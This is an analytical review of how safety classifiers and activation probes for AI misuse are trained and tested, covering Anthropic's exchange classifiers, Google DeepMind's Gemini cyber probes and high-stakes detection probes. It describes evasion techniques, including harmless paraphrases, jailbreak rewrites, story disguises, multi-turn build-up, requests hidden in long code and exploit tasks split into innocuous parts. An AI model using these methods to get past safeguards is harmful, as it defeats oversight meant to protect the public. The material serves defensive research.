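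Long answers can pass without being useful. Suppose each page of loosely related text has a 20% chance of mentioning any given topic. One page would cover 2.4 of the 12 topics on average and usually fail, while three pages would cover 5.9 and usually pass, even though they might not explain how to bake the loaf.

A harmless paraphrase can pass too. In an example from Sharma and colleagues, a question about extracting the poison ricin became one about extracting protein from bean mash. Legitimate laboratory work uses many of the same techniques, so an honest answer to the new question can match a good part of the rubric. The researchers found that the most successful reports relied mainly on long answers and harmless paraphrases. They believe many of the high-scoring answers were much less useful than a helpful-only model's.

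Both errors would put the label 1 on particular kinds of harmless text, where label noise would do the most damage to a classifier trained on these labels. The grader can also wrongly give the label 0 to a correct answer that takes a different route from the reference answers, because it may match few topics.

A correctly graded transcript can still give a wrong impression of the classifier. One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but the researchers found that the classifier had flagged the harmful answers and a bug had let through up to 128 tokens after a flag.

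### Labelling the whole exchange

Attackers got past Anthropic's earlier safeguards by exploiting the fact that one classifier saw only prompts and the other saw only answers.

More examples could not have fully closed this gap. Suppose a prompt tells the model to use an innocent word for a dangerous chemical. The answer might then be word for word the same as one that a harmless user would get. If a classifier that reads only answers is trained on this text *n* times, *k* of them with the label 1, the loss is lowest when it gives the text a probability of *k*/*n*. More copies make *n* larger but don't help the classifier tell the harmful ones from the harmless ones. Once the prompt is part of the input, the two cases are different texts and can have different scores.

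Cunningham and colleagues therefore built an exchange classifier, which judges the prompt and answer together. It scores the prompt first, then updates its score as the model writes the answer. They used their standard prompt classifier, which they had trained on synthetic data, and gave it both sides of the conversation without any special training.

Constitutional Classifiers++ compares the two designs by counting high-risk vulnerabilities, which are attacks that get answers to more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Attackers found 13 in 695,000 attempts against the separate classifiers and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier, so the rate fell by about half. With so few vulnerabilities, the drop could be due to chance. At the old rate, 226,000 attempts would produce about four on average, and two or fewer about a fifth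 of the time. The new system also used a larger model to read the answers, which increased compute by 50% and may account for some of the improvement.

Constitutional Classifiers++ defines the label 1 as the presence of harmful content that requires refusal, but doesn't specify how to label an exchange with a dangerous question and a harmless answer. Labeling it 1 teaches the classifier to flag the question itself, while labeling it 0 means the classifier has to wait for the answer.

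### One label for thousands of predictions

A chatbot shows its answer as it writes, so a probe that guards it has to predict at every token, but the training data has only one label per exchange.

Cunningham and colleagues use two exchanges that start the same way to explain the problem. Suppose both open with a discussion of how insecticides work. Exchange A then moves on to producing a nerve agent and is labeled 1, while exchange B stays with garden pests and is labeled 0. A token's activation depends only on that token and earlier ones, so the activations in the shared opening are identical. The probe therefore has to give each of these tokens the same probability *p* in both exchanges.

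The ordinary loss adds −log *p* for exchange A and −log(1 − *p*) for exchange B. The sum is lowest at *p* = 0.5, so training pushes the probe towards 0.5 on entirely harmless text. That is the correct probability that the conversation will turn harmful, but the safeguard has to detect whether it already has.

Long exchanges make this worse. If exchange A has 2,000 tokens and only the last 50 are harmful, 97.5% of the terms in its loss train the probe to give harmless text a high score.

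The researchers made two changes to the loss. They first average the raw scores over a sliding window of *M* tokens:

*z̄*ₜ = (1/*M*) Σ *z*ₜ₋ₖ, summed over *k* = 0, 1, …, *M* − 1

They then give each position *t* a weight that grows with its averaged score:

*v*ₜ = exp(*z̄*ₜ/*τ*) / Σₛ exp(*z̄*ₛ/*τ*)

The loss for an exchange with the label *y* is

*L* = Σₜ *v*ₜ × BCE(*y*, σ(*z̄*ₜ))

where BCE is the binary cross-entropy and σ is the sigmoid function. The researchers used *M* = 16 and *τ* = 1. A very small *τ* would put all the weight on the highest-scoring position, and a very large one would weight all positions equally.

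To see what the weights do, let *a* be the total weight of the shared opening in exchange A and *b* its total weight in exchange B. If the weights are held fixed for a moment, the opening contributes

−*a* log *p* − *b* log(1 − *p*)

which is lowest at *p* = *a*/(*a* + *b*). With equal weights for all positions and exchanges of the same length, *a* equals *b* and the result is 0.5 again.

Now suppose that each exchange has 100 positions, 90 in the opening and 10 in the continuation. The harmful continuation scores +4 and the harmless one −4. If the opening scores 0, it has 14% of the weight in exchange A, where the harmful continuation has the rest, and almost 100% in exchange B. The best value of *p* is therefore about 0.12. Moving the opening's score towards that value further reduces its weight in exchange A, which lowers the best value again.

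The full losses show the same preference:

| Loss | Opening scores 0 | Opening scores −4 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, exchange A | 0.63 | 3.62 |
| Equal weights, exchange B | 0.63 | 0.02 |
| **Equal weights, total** | **1.25** | **3.64** |
| Softmax weights, exchange A | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Softmax weights, exchange B | 0.69 | 0.02 |
| **Softmax weights, total** | **0.81** | **0.05** |

The probe does better with equal weights if it gives the harmless opening a probability of 0.5, but with softmax weights it does better by scoring the opening low and raising the score only when the harmful passage appears.

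The probe can't reduce its loss by giving everything a low score, because the weights in each exchange add up to 1. If all 100 positions in exchange A scored −4, they would have equal weights and the loss would be 4.02.

Softmax weighting greatly increases the loss from false alarms in harmless exchanges. If one position in exchange B scored +4 and the other 99 scored −4, the loss would be 0.06 with equal weights and 3.89 with softmax weights. The larger penalty suits a system in which a single flag can stop an answer, but it also means one odd token could dominate the loss for a whole exchange. Averaging scores over a window helps prevent this. If a lone token scores 10 among tokens at −3, the window average is about −2.2, which no longer suggests harm.

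In the researchers' tests, averaging and softmax weighting each reduced the share of successful attacks, and using both reduced it most. Windows much shorter or longer than 16 tokens gave worse results. The combination also worked better than a loss based on the highest score so far, which Sharma and colleagues had used to fine-tune their classifier for answers. With that loss, only the highest-scoring position affects the weights at each training step, which can make training unstable.

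The training data needs harmless exchanges that begin in similar ways to the harmful ones. If an opening appears only in harmful exchanges, then *b* is 0 in the formula for *p*, and the best value of *p* is 1. A probe trained on such data could learn to flag a role-play frame or a long technical introduction before anyone has asked for anything harmful. Anthropic's synthetic pipeline can supply some of the harmless exchanges, because it writes both a harmful and a harmless answer to the same query, but they only help if the exchange with the harmless answer is labeled 0.

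### Soft labels and a quarter of the data

The synthetic pipeline gives each exchange a hard label, 0 or 1. Cunningham and colleagues replaced these with soft labels, which are probabilities of harm. They fine-tuned a copy of Claude Sonnet 4 as a classifier, had it score every exchange, and trained the probe to match the scores.

The probes performed about equally well with soft and hard labels, although soft labels could plausibly help with label noise. If a query has drifted off its category but kept the label 1, a good classifier might score it 0.2, which would be a better training target for the probe. A soft label can also mark an exchange as borderline. One possible reason soft labels made little difference is that the larger classifier was trained with the same constitution and data, so it may repeat the consistent errors and correct only the random ones, which matter less.

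A developer with labelled synthetic data can therefore skip soft labels, which require fine-tuning a large classifier and running it on every exchange. Soft labels may be more useful for unlabelled text, such as real traffic, though the researchers didn't test this.

Unlike the earlier fine-tuned classifiers, the probe didn't improve with more than about 25% of the exchange data, probably because it has few weights to fit. In the paper's example of Gemma 3 27B, a probe that reads every layer has 46 × 4,096 weights, or about 188,000. The paper doesn't give the size of the full dataset, so another developer can't use the 25% figure to work out how many examples to collect.

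Cunningham and colleagues suggest improving the training data with automated red teaming, text that better represents real traffic, and synthetic examples that teach the classifier where the boundary lies.

### Testing on attackers left out of training

The test set had about 7,000 exchanges from human red-teamers. Cunningham and colleagues included only red-teamers whose exchanges had never been used to train classifiers, which implies that Anthropic trained some classifiers on other red-teamers' exchanges.

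Splitting the data by person makes sense because an attacker who finds a promising method tends to reuse it. Suppose someone sends 500 versions of the same role-play. A random split that puts 80% of exchanges into training would put about 400 versions there and 100 in the test set, so the test would partly measure memorization of that role-play. Splitting by person keeps all 500 versions in the same set, although people in different sets may still copy the same public jailbreak.

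With each classifier set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, the best probe, which used activations from every layer, missed about 1.4% of attacks. It did better than a small fine-tuned classifier and almost as well as one built from Claude Haiku 4.5, which is about three times as large as the small one. Probes that used fewer layers did worse.

The 1.4% isn't the same as a false negative rate, because many attempts in such a dataset may have failed for reasons other than the probe. The paper doesn't report how many of the 7,000 answers were harmful. If the rate covers all 7,000 exchanges, about 98 attacks succeeded. The probe would then have missed 2.8% of the harmful answers if there were 3,500 of them, or 9.8% if there were 1,000.

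The scoring also favours the probe. The rubric grader judged the complete answer, but an attack counted as blocked if the probe flagged it at any point. An attacker may already have read most of a recipe by the time a late flag stops the answer. The researchers acknowledge this may make the attack success rate look too low. They also cut the conversations off at 20,000 tokens, so the test provides little evidence about very long ones. As in the test of the 2025 probes, the attackers were not trying to fool the probe.

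The probe flagged more harmless science requests than the fine-tuned classifiers did, though the paper doesn't say how many more. All of them refused the same share of WildChat. The difference can arise when thresholds are set on WildChat because few ordinary conversations are about science. If 2% of conversations were about science, and every false flag fell on those, an overall refusal rate of 0.1% would mean refusing 5% of science conversations. A developer could measure the problem by separately reporting the false positive rate on a held-out set of harmless science exchanges.

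### Results from the production system

The results for Anthropic's production system describe the probe combined with a second classifier, built from Claude Haiku 4.5. For each exchange that the probe escalates, the system combines the two raw scores:

*z* = 0.55 × *z*(probe) + 0.45 × *z*(classifier)

For example, an exchange with a probe score of 3 and a classifier score of −1 gets a final score of 1.2. A low enough classifier score can therefore offset a false alarm from the probe.

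In December 2025, Cunningham and colleagues ran a silent trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic and the full system would have refused 0.05%, so the second stage cleared about 109 of every 110 escalated exchanges. Anthropic describes the 0.05% as the refusal rate on harmless queries, but the paper defines it as the share of all queries refused, so some of the refusals may have been correct.

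Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the system and made about 198,000 attempts. After 30 hours of work they found one high-risk vulnerability, but they found no jailbreak that answered all eight questions with half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. The rate of high-risk vulnerabilities, 0.005 per thousand attempts, was the lowest of the four systems in the paper.

Attackers found one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts on the system with the probe, which is too little evidence to show that adding the probe improved security. They had found five in 569,000 attempts on the previous system, which used two fine-tuned classifiers in sequence. At that rate, attackers would find one or none in 198,000 attempts about half the time. The result does support the claim that the new system was roughly as hard to break while using about an eighth of the compute.

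Bounty participants may also miss attacks that other people can find. Expert red-teamers outside the programme discovered universal jailbreaks for the earlier two-stage system, using automated tools and substantial effort. Bounty transcripts would not contain those attacks, so training or testing on the transcripts would leave a gap in coverage of the most capable attackers.

### Newer data for cybersecurity probes

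Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, describes a similar pair of classifiers for cyber misuse. The developers started with exchanges that broke Anthropic's rules and altered them to resemble the jailbreaks that worried them most. They then repeatedly added attacks from automated red teaming and gave more weight to long agentic tasks, because such tasks make large-scale abuse possible. This follows one of the suggestions in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. The card doesn't give the dataset's size or the proportions of its parts.

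The probe in this system escalates whatever it flags as related to cybersecurity, and the probe's score and the second classifier's score together determine what is blocked. If the probe's training labels follow that description, an ordinary question about securing a server should be labeled 1 for the probe and 0 for the final decision. The probe for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons had a narrower target. Cunningham and colleagues said that it detected jailbreak attempts, in contrast to OpenAI's topic filter.

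Anthropic also used its monitoring probes to collect test data. To measure how often the safeguards blocked requests to find software vulnerabilities, it sampled real traffic that the probes had flagged, then used a language model to grade it. This finds relevant examples efficiently, but the test will omit any kind of request that the probes miss.

Claude Fable 5.2 followed in November. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that early testing recorded about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1, with drops of about 60% for cybersecurity and 40% for biology. It also reports that Anthropic considers the safeguards equally robust. Better training data, a higher threshold or a narrower definition of what to block could each produce such a drop.

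External tests of Fable 5.1 point to a limit of exchange labels. Anthropic reports that the testing company Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours trying to get working exploits for known vulnerabilities. In ten sessions, the testers split a task into requests that were each defensive or educational, and never showed the model the target or the overall goal. Four of these sessions produced a working exploit, each time with a weaker model supplying the critical steps. Anthropic expects weaker models could do about as well on their own, so an attacker would probably gain little in practice.

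Under Anthropic's policy, the label 0 was correct for each of those requests. Relabelling them as harmful would train the classifier to block the ordinary security work they resemble. To detect this kind of attack, a developer would need labels for sets of related conversations and a classifier that takes a whole set as input.

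## Google DeepMind's expert-labelled data for cyber-misuse probes on Gemini

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind used a much smaller training set than Anthropic's for their cyber-misuse probes. They had cybersecurity experts choose and label the main examples instead of generating the dataset from a written constitution. They added synthetic conversations and ordinary Gemini traffic, then trained the probes on activations from the middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probes classify only the user's input, so they can't use Gemini's answer to help classify an ambiguous request.

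### Why cyber requests are hard to label

A constitution for chemical weapons can point to a treaty's list of chemicals, but cybersecurity has no such list because attackers and defenders do much of the same work. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from an industry body, gives the example of finding a vulnerability, which an attacker does to exploit it and a defender does to patch it first. The report adds that an advanced capability today may become common defensive practice later, so a label that is correct now can become outdated.

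One of the attack prompts in Google DeepMind's data is "How do I execute a SQL injection attack". This kind of attack inserts commands into a database through an input such as a website's login form. The hard negatives include questions from learners on educational security platforms, and one of those learners could easily type the same prompt word for word. To label it, an expert has to know where the text came from or apply a rule about how much detail counts as harmful. The probe is given neither the source of the text nor the rule.

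Attack requests also share some features with ordinary coding requests, though fewer than with defensive ones. A probe that reacts too strongly to security vocabulary will wrongly flag requests from defenders, and one that reacts too strongly to code will do the same to programmers, who send far more prompts.

### Where the examples came from

The data has nine kinds of example:

| Kind of example | Label | Source | In training | In the test |
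|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short attacks | 1 | Chosen and labelled by experts | 1,928 | 918 |
| Short hard negatives | 0 | Chosen and labelled by experts | Yes, number not given | Yes, number not given |
| Multi-turn attacks | 1 | Synthetic conversations that start innocently and turn malicious | 41 | 320 |
| Multi-turn hard negatives | 0 | Synthetic security conversations that never turn malicious | Yes, number not given | Yes, number not given |
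| Ordinary prompts | 0 | Coding and chat traffic without personal data, and data for training Gemini | 1,206 | 33,132 |
| Very long harmless prompts | 0 | Ordinary coding prompts with whole code repositories added | None | 812 |
| Very long attacks | 1 | Attack requests placed before, after or between repositories | None | 436 at most |
| Known jailbreaks | 1 | Short attacks rewritten by a fixed list of functions | None | 17,108 |
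| Model-written attacks | 1 | Short attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro turned into stories | None | 431 |

The multi-turn hard negatives are meant to stop a probe from flagging every long conversation about security. For training, the researchers built these harmless conversations by joining single-turn ones. This is easy to do, but a joined conversation may change subject abruptly, while an attacker builds on the previous answer. A probe might therefore learn to treat abrupt changes of subject as the sign that a conversation is harmless, rather than the absence of an attack.

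The researchers presumably labelled random traffic 0 because attacks are rare, without having an expert read each prompt. This should cause little label noise. If one prompt in 10,000 were an attack, about three of the 33,132 test prompts would be mislabelled, far fewer than the roughly 230 that the researchers' chosen probe flagged.

Real traffic also has an advantage over synthetic harmless text because it contains the requests people actually send, including ones nobody would think to put in a list of categories. But it comes from particular products, and people may use a coding assistant differently from a chatbot.

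### Keeping the test different from the training data

Kramár and colleagues accounted for this by training on traffic from one Google product and testing on traffic from another. They also set the threshold using only non-coding prompts and measured false alarms using only coding prompts. A probe that had learned to treat code as suspicious would therefore raise many false alarms in the test, even if its threshold had looked fine on the non-coding prompts.

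The researchers removed 1,711 of the 2,147 very long attack prompts because they contained requests that were also in the short training data. The remaining 436 test whether a probe can find a request it wasn't trained on within a large amount of code.

The paper's descriptions of the data splits are not fully consistent. According to its main table, the researchers set thresholds using only ordinary prompts and short attacks. But an appendix lists validation examples of kinds that the main table reserves for testing, including 4,277 jailbreaks and 103 model-written attacks. If the researchers used these examples to set thresholds, they kept these kinds of attack out of the probes' training but not out of the whole development process.

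Some tests were also smaller than the appendix suggests. Almost every published miss rate for long attacks is a whole number divided by 231, so the test probably used 231 long attacks. The other rates suggest 431 short attacks, 259 multi-turn attacks, 149 short hard negatives and only 61 multi-turn hard negatives. If so, the chosen probe's 11.48% false positive rate on multi-turn hard negatives is 7 conversations out of 61, and the true rate could easily be 5% or 20%.

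### What the error weights value

The researchers combined the error rates into one number:

*E* = Σ *w*ᵢ*e*ᵢ / Σ *w*ᵢ

Here *e*ᵢ is the error rate on one kind of data and *w*ᵢ is its weight. The weight is 50 for false alarms on ordinary prompts, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on hard negatives. For each probe, they chose the threshold and the best of 100 random starting points by minimising this number on the validation data.

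With these weights, one percentage point of false alarms on ordinary traffic counts as much as ten points of missed attacks. In the earlier example of a service that gets 10 attacks per million prompts, one missed attack would count as much as about 10,000 false alarms.

By giving hard negatives a low weight, the researchers accept that the probe will flag some defensive questions. This hardly affects most users, who rarely ask such questions. But a security professional might ask them all day, and the chosen probe flagged 6.71% of the short ones.

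The weights don't measure how useful each kind of example is for training. The training loss is ordinary cross-entropy without these weights, so a hard negative can still affect the probe a lot. If the main table of splits is right, hard negatives didn't affect the threshold, because the validation data contained none.

In an earlier version, the researchers gave missed attacks a weight of 1. They changed it because the probes missed too many attacks. The chosen design did as follows under each weighting:

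| Error | Missed attacks weighted 1 | Missed attacks weighted 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding prompts flagged | 0.21% | 0.7% |
| Short hard negatives flagged | 2.01% | 6.71% |
| Short attacks missed | 16.71% | 8.58% |
| Multi-turn attacks missed | 39.38% | 26.25% |
| Model-written attacks missed | 69.61% | 42.46% |

The training data was the same in both columns, so a reader can compare two datasets by their miss rates only if the thresholds were set with the same priorities.

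The paper reports an overall error of 2.64% for the chosen probe, but its published formula gives about 4.2%. Giving each of the five miss rates a weight of 2 instead of 5 reproduces the reported figures for all the designs, to within rounding. Missed attacks therefore seem to count for less in the overall ranking than the formula implies. This doesn't affect the separate error rates.

The ranking also depends heavily on a few long prompts. Very long harmless prompts have a weight of 50, and the test has only 812 of them, so wrongly flagging one more raises the overall error by about 0.05 percentage points. The three best probes trained only on short data are within 0.14 points of each other, a gap that three such flags could close. Kramár and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between them.

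### Long prompts: new data or a new design

The long prompts average more than 900,000 tokens, enough to hide a request among several code repositories. An attention probe fails on requests hidden this way. It learns how much weight to give each token and takes a weighted average over the whole text.

Suppose a harmful request has 50 tokens and the probe gives each of them 150 times the weight of an ordinary token. In a prompt of 2,000 tokens, the request gets 79% of the total weight. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, it gets less than 1%, so the harmless code determines the score.

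The chosen probe computes the same kind of weighted average, but within each window of ten tokens, and then takes the highest result. The amount of code elsewhere in the prompt can't dilute a window. These were the results:

| Probe | Long harmless prompts flagged | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| Attention probe, trained on short data | 0.0% | 87.88% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long data | 1.17% | 1.34% |
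| Chosen probe, trained on short data | 1.23% | 3.03% |
| Highest single-token scores, 20 added together, trained on short data | 82.14% | 0.0% |

New data and a new design each closed most of the gap. If the tests were the same size, the difference between 1.34% and 3.03% would be only about four prompts. False alarms matter too, because the probe in the last row caught every long attack by flagging most long prompts.

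Training on long prompts cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. Long prompts are easy to make, but their activations take up a lot of memory. If a model's activation for each token were 5,000 two-byte numbers, one layer's activations for a 900,000-token prompt would fill 9 gigabytes. The researchers couldn't fit the whole dataset into their accelerators' memory, so they had to build a system to move it in and out.

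A new probe design could replace long training prompts because the short examples covered the content of the requests. When a harmful request comes at the start of a long prompt, its activations are the same as in a short prompt, since they don't depend on later text. The probe only has to avoid losing the signal when it combines the scores. A request at the end is harder to detect because the 900,000 tokens of code before it can affect its activations. The researchers don't report results by position, which would show whether this effect matters.

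Google DeepMind also searched through about 2,500 probe designs using AlphaEvolve, its system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score. The best probe missed 4.76% of long attacks. It was trained on short data, but the search scored designs partly on long prompts, so this result is a weaker test of how well training on short data generalises to long prompts.

### Known jailbreaks

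The linear probe that averages its scores missed 70.48% of known jailbreaks, while the chosen probe missed 2.41%. Neither probe had trained on jailbreaks. Dilution again explains part of the gap. Some of the jailbreak functions only add text, such as a string of odd characters after the request. Extra text at the end can lower the average score but not the highest window score.

The comparison may exaggerate the benefit of the new design. On public datasets with a different model, the researchers' linear probe did much worse than an ordinary logistic regression from earlier work, with a median AUROC of 0.814 against 0.944. They attribute this to training settings that suited much larger probes. If the same settings hurt the linear probe on Gemini, a better-trained one might have caught some of the jailbreaks it missed.

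The chosen probe missed 2.41% of jailbreaks but 8.58% of plain attacks, even though the jailbreaks are rewritten versions of the short attacks in the test. Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to act as a classifier, missed similar shares, 8.74% of jailbreaks and 8.58% of plain attacks. Rewriting the attacks as jailbreaks seems to have raised the probe's scores. The rewrites may have added windows that happened to score highly, or Gemini's activations may already mark a jailbreak as suspicious.

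The test contains no harmless prompts disguised in the same ways, so it can't show whether the probe would flag a cooking question followed by the same odd characters.

A probe that did well on one unfamiliar kind of input could do poorly on another. An early AlphaEvolve probe design missed 7.79% of long attacks but 42.28% of known jailbreaks.

### Multi-turn attacks and stories

The chosen probe still missed 26.25% of multi-turn attacks. Some designs missed far fewer, but mainly because they flagged almost any long conversation about security:

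| Classifier | Multi-turn attacks missed | Harmless multi-turn conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged | 63.32% | 8.20% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 5.41% | 75.41% |
| Chosen probe | 26.25% | 11.48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 13.51% | 19.67% |

Without the harmless conversations, the moving-average probe would look like the best of the four. These multi-turn hard negatives are probably most useful in this study for testing probes, not for training them.

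The training data contained only 41 multi-turn attacks, about 1% of the 3,175 listed examples. The researchers kept only a small part of their cyber and multi-turn data to balance the mixture. More examples of these attacks might help a lot, since 41 can cover only a few of the ways an attacker might build up to a request. But they might help little if a probe on one layer can't easily detect intent spread over several messages. Training the same design on 40, 400 and 4,000 multi-turn attacks would help show which is the case, but the paper includes no such test.

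The chosen probe did even worse on attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories. It missed 42.46% of them, about five times its miss rate on plain attacks. A better way of combining scores helps when the text contains an explicit request, but a story may only imply the request, so it may have no ten-token window that looks harmful.

A stronger classifier helps only partly, since Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 20.65% of the stories and Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 33.87%. Kramár and colleagues also combined the chosen probe with Flash, sending Flash the 8% of prompts on which the probe was least certain. The combination had a lower overall error than the probe or Flash alone, although the error bars are wide.

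### Checking that a story is still an attack

To check whether a story had lost its harmful request, the researchers compared answers, much as Sharma and colleagues did for transformed prompts. Gemini answered the story, a helpful-only version of Gemini answered the original request, and a language model compared the two answers. An attack counted as successful only if the probe did not flag it and the answer to the story was at least as harmful as the answer to the original request.

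This test is strict because a story that gets only half of a working exploit fails if the reference contains all of it, even though half might still help an attacker.

It's not entirely clear how the check affects the 42.46% miss rate. The test has 431 stories, and the error rates imply the same number of short attacks, so the researchers apparently didn't drop any stories. Suppose 100 of the stories had lost their request. If the check counts those as failed attacks, all 183 of the probe's misses come from the other 331 stories, and it missed 55% of working attacks. If the published rate ignores the check and the probe correctly didn't flag any of the 100, it missed only 83 of the other 331, or 25%. Reporting the miss rate for the stories that passed the check would settle this.

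The researchers had first built a more complicated attacker. It got up to ten turns, and after each one it learned whether it had avoided detection and whether the answer was harmful. To judge whether this feedback helped, they compared it with making independent first attempts. If *M* of *N* first attempts succeed, the chance that at least one of *T* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *M*/*N*)^*T*

At a success rate of 4 in 20, ten independent attempts would include at least one success 89% of the time. Across 100 requests, the attacker with feedback did worse than this baseline, so Google DeepMind used single attempts. Improving the attacker's instructions with AlphaEvolve raised the success rate of a single attempt from 20% to 26%. Developers who want model-written attacks as training data may therefore get more from their budget with many independent attempts than with a few long ones that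 use feedback.

An early version of the success check mislabelled missing answers as successes, and AlphaEvolve began producing prompts so long that they crashed the servers. The researchers then counted missing answers as failures. Without that change, a dataset of "successful attacks" from this process could have filled with very long prompts that got no answer.

### Suspected errors in the expert labels

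Kramár and colleagues suspect that labelling errors explain some of the poor scores. The results on plain attacks offer some support for this. Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 16.01% of these undisguised attacks, and Flash missed 8.58%. Flash also flagged 14.09% of the short hard negatives. Either these models are bad at recognising openly worded attacks, or they classify attacks by different criteria from the experts.

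The researchers tried eight other prompts for the Gemini classifiers. Some caught more attacks but raised more false alarms, others did the reverse, and none was better than the original on both. This would fit if part of the disagreement was about where to set the threshold for an attack, but it could equally mean that some of the prompts being classified really are hard to classify.

The developers don't report having the test prompts relabelled. A second group of experts could do this without seeing the original labels, starting with the prompts where several classifiers disagree with the label in the same way. They would also need to label a random sample of the rest. Even then, two careful experts might disagree about the SQL injection question, and the developers would have to write down a rule.

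### How much the training mix mattered

According to the paper's abstract, broad generalisation needs both a good probe design and diverse training data. The evidence for probe design is much stronger. The researchers compared many designs on the same data, but only one experiment changed the data while keeping the design the same, by training the attention probe with and without long prompts.

Training on long data had little effect except on long prompts. The attention probe's miss rate fell from 35.91% to 29.34% on multi-turn attacks and from 43.39% to 35.50% on stories, but rose from 2.40% to 3.33% on known jailbreaks. The probe also flagged 0.6% of ordinary prompts, up from 0.3%, so at least part of the improvement may have come from a lower threshold for flagging.

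The paper includes no version of the training set without hard negatives, without multi-turn conversations or with twice as much ordinary traffic. We therefore can't tell how much the expert labelling contributed, or whether synthetic attacks would have worked as well as the 1,928 that experts chose. The appendix on other datasets doesn't answer this either, because it uses Gemma 2 9B on subjects such as ethics and news, and each dataset supplies both the training and the test examples.

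Those results show why it matters to test on varied data. When probes were tested on the same kind of data they were trained on, the attention probe was among the best designs. A developer who ran only that test could have chosen it for Gemini and then missed most attacks in very long prompts.

### Probes in later Gemini models

Google strengthened its safeguards several times during 2026. Help Net Security's *Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber becomes a vulnerability hunter* (2026) quotes a Google director as saying that Gemini 3.6 Flash, released in July, was substantially more resistant to jailbreaks. The director added that training had also aimed to reduce refusals of beneficial requests. Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, still lists jailbreak resistance as something the company is working to improve.

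Gemini 4 Argon followed in October. The blogger thezvi writes in *Gemini 4 Argon* that the model's safeguards include "introspection probes" alongside prompted and fine-tuned classifiers, fixed text patterns and monitors that read its reasoning. He also complains that Google keeps the details vague to protect trade secrets. Punto Informatico's *Gemini 4 Argon*, an Italian news report, describes a layer of internal components that detects harmful inputs that look harmless. These may be the same probes, in which case they are used for the task on which the January probes did worst.

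Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) evaluates coverage and adversarial robustness separately, with cybersecurity results for each. The separation is useful for building datasets because the two kinds of failure call for different training examples. A safeguard can miss a plainly worded request because its training data left out the subject, or miss a familiar request because it is disguised in a new way.

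Google has also begun to base access partly on who the user is. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors at finding and fixing* (2026) reports that Gemini 4 Carbon, a model for software engineering and security work, would go first to a subset of cyber defenders and then to other trusted partners. Google plans to use their feedback to refine the safeguards before a wider release. Defenders' prompts could supply realistic hard negatives, if Google is allowed to train on them. Google would also have some reason to trust these users' purpose, which can't be determined from the text of a question about SQL injection alone.

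## Synthetic training examples tested on real conversations

Google DeepMind could train its probes on real Gemini traffic and expert-labelled requests. Many developers have neither, so they train on text written by a language model, and the probe is useful only if it also works on what people write. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) tested whether such probes do in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, and published their synthetic data and the prompts that produced it. Their probes detect high-stakes situations rather than misuse, but the data comes from a pipeline much like the one for constitution-generated prompts. A situation is high-stakes if a language model's output could have serious consequences, as when a patient who means no harm asks about chest pain.

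### Generating pairs of situations

When McKenzie and colleagues asked GPT-4o directly for high-stakes and low-stakes messages, the model relied too much on particular words, so they had it first write a pair of situations for a given topic, type of person and kind of impact. Given the environment as the topic, teachers and students as the people, and permanent harm as the impact, GPT-4o wrote about a class that finds dead fish near a chemical plant and a class that is losing interest in its compost bin.

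GPT-4o then wrote a message for each situation. The two messages had to match in tone, length, language and format, and be as similar as the situations allowed. In this example, both are anxious questions in English, so a probe can't use anxiety to tell them apart. But pairing only controls the attributes that the developers think to match, so the probe could still use the subject, which is pollution in one message and compost in the other.

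The dataset has about 8,000 messages in four languages, four tones and four lengths. Only 1,377 are written as prompts to a language model, and another 1,518 are questions. The rest are statements, such as a character's view of the situation. McKenzie and colleagues trained probes on one language, tone, length or format at a time, tested them on the others, and found that the change had no significant effect on accuracy. But GPT-4o wrote all the messages, so this test couldn't show whether the probes depended on GPT-4o's style.

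### Ambiguous cases and telltale words

GPT-4o labelled the messages by rating each one's stakes from 1 to 10 and its own confidence in the rating on the same scale. Ratings of 1 to 3 became "low" and ratings of 8 to 10 became "high". McKenzie and colleagues discarded everything in between, along with any rating whose confidence was below 8. Rating the finished messages can catch those that don't match the situation they were written for. Giving each message its situation's label would miss these mismatches. For example, one message written for a high-stakes situation was only a vague remark about honesty and disclosing an error.

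The filter also removes the borderline examples that could help train a probe to find the boundary. McKenzie and colleagues filtered their outside test data similarly and balanced it so that half the examples were high-stakes. A deployed probe would also have to score the ambiguous conversations that the test leaves out.

To find words that gave away the label, they trained a classifier using only which words each message contained and how often. Words like "crisis" and "emergency" predicted high stakes, while "minor", "simple" and even "whiskers" predicted low stakes. They then removed the messages with the most misleading words. They report that the word classifier was 88.9% accurate on the training data, but don't say whether they measured this before or after removing those messages.

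Some of that accuracy is legitimate, since people do use the word "emergency" in emergencies. But the finished probe relied on such words too much. It classified a question about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit as high-stakes, and the classification changed when the researchers deleted "emergency". Phrases like "minor wound" sometimes lowered the probe's scores in serious situations.

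### How far performance fell

McKenzie and colleagues tested the probes on six outside datasets. The last column measures how much the distribution of words differs from that of the training data, where 0 means no difference:

| Test data | Examples | Average tokens | Difference in word use |
|---|---|---|---|
| New synthetic messages | Not given | 99 | 0.02 |
| Chatbot conversations (Anthropic HH-RLHF) | 2,984 | 276 | 1.77 |
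| Red-team prompts (Aya Redteaming) | 1,513 | 23 | 0.82 |
| Agents using software tools (ToolACE) | 734 | 804 | 2.11 |
| Medical reports (MT Samples) | 604 | 785 | 1.76 |
| Social media posts about mental health | 540 | 170 | 1.81 |
| Doctor–patient conversations (MTS Dialog) | 86 | 328 | 2.50 |

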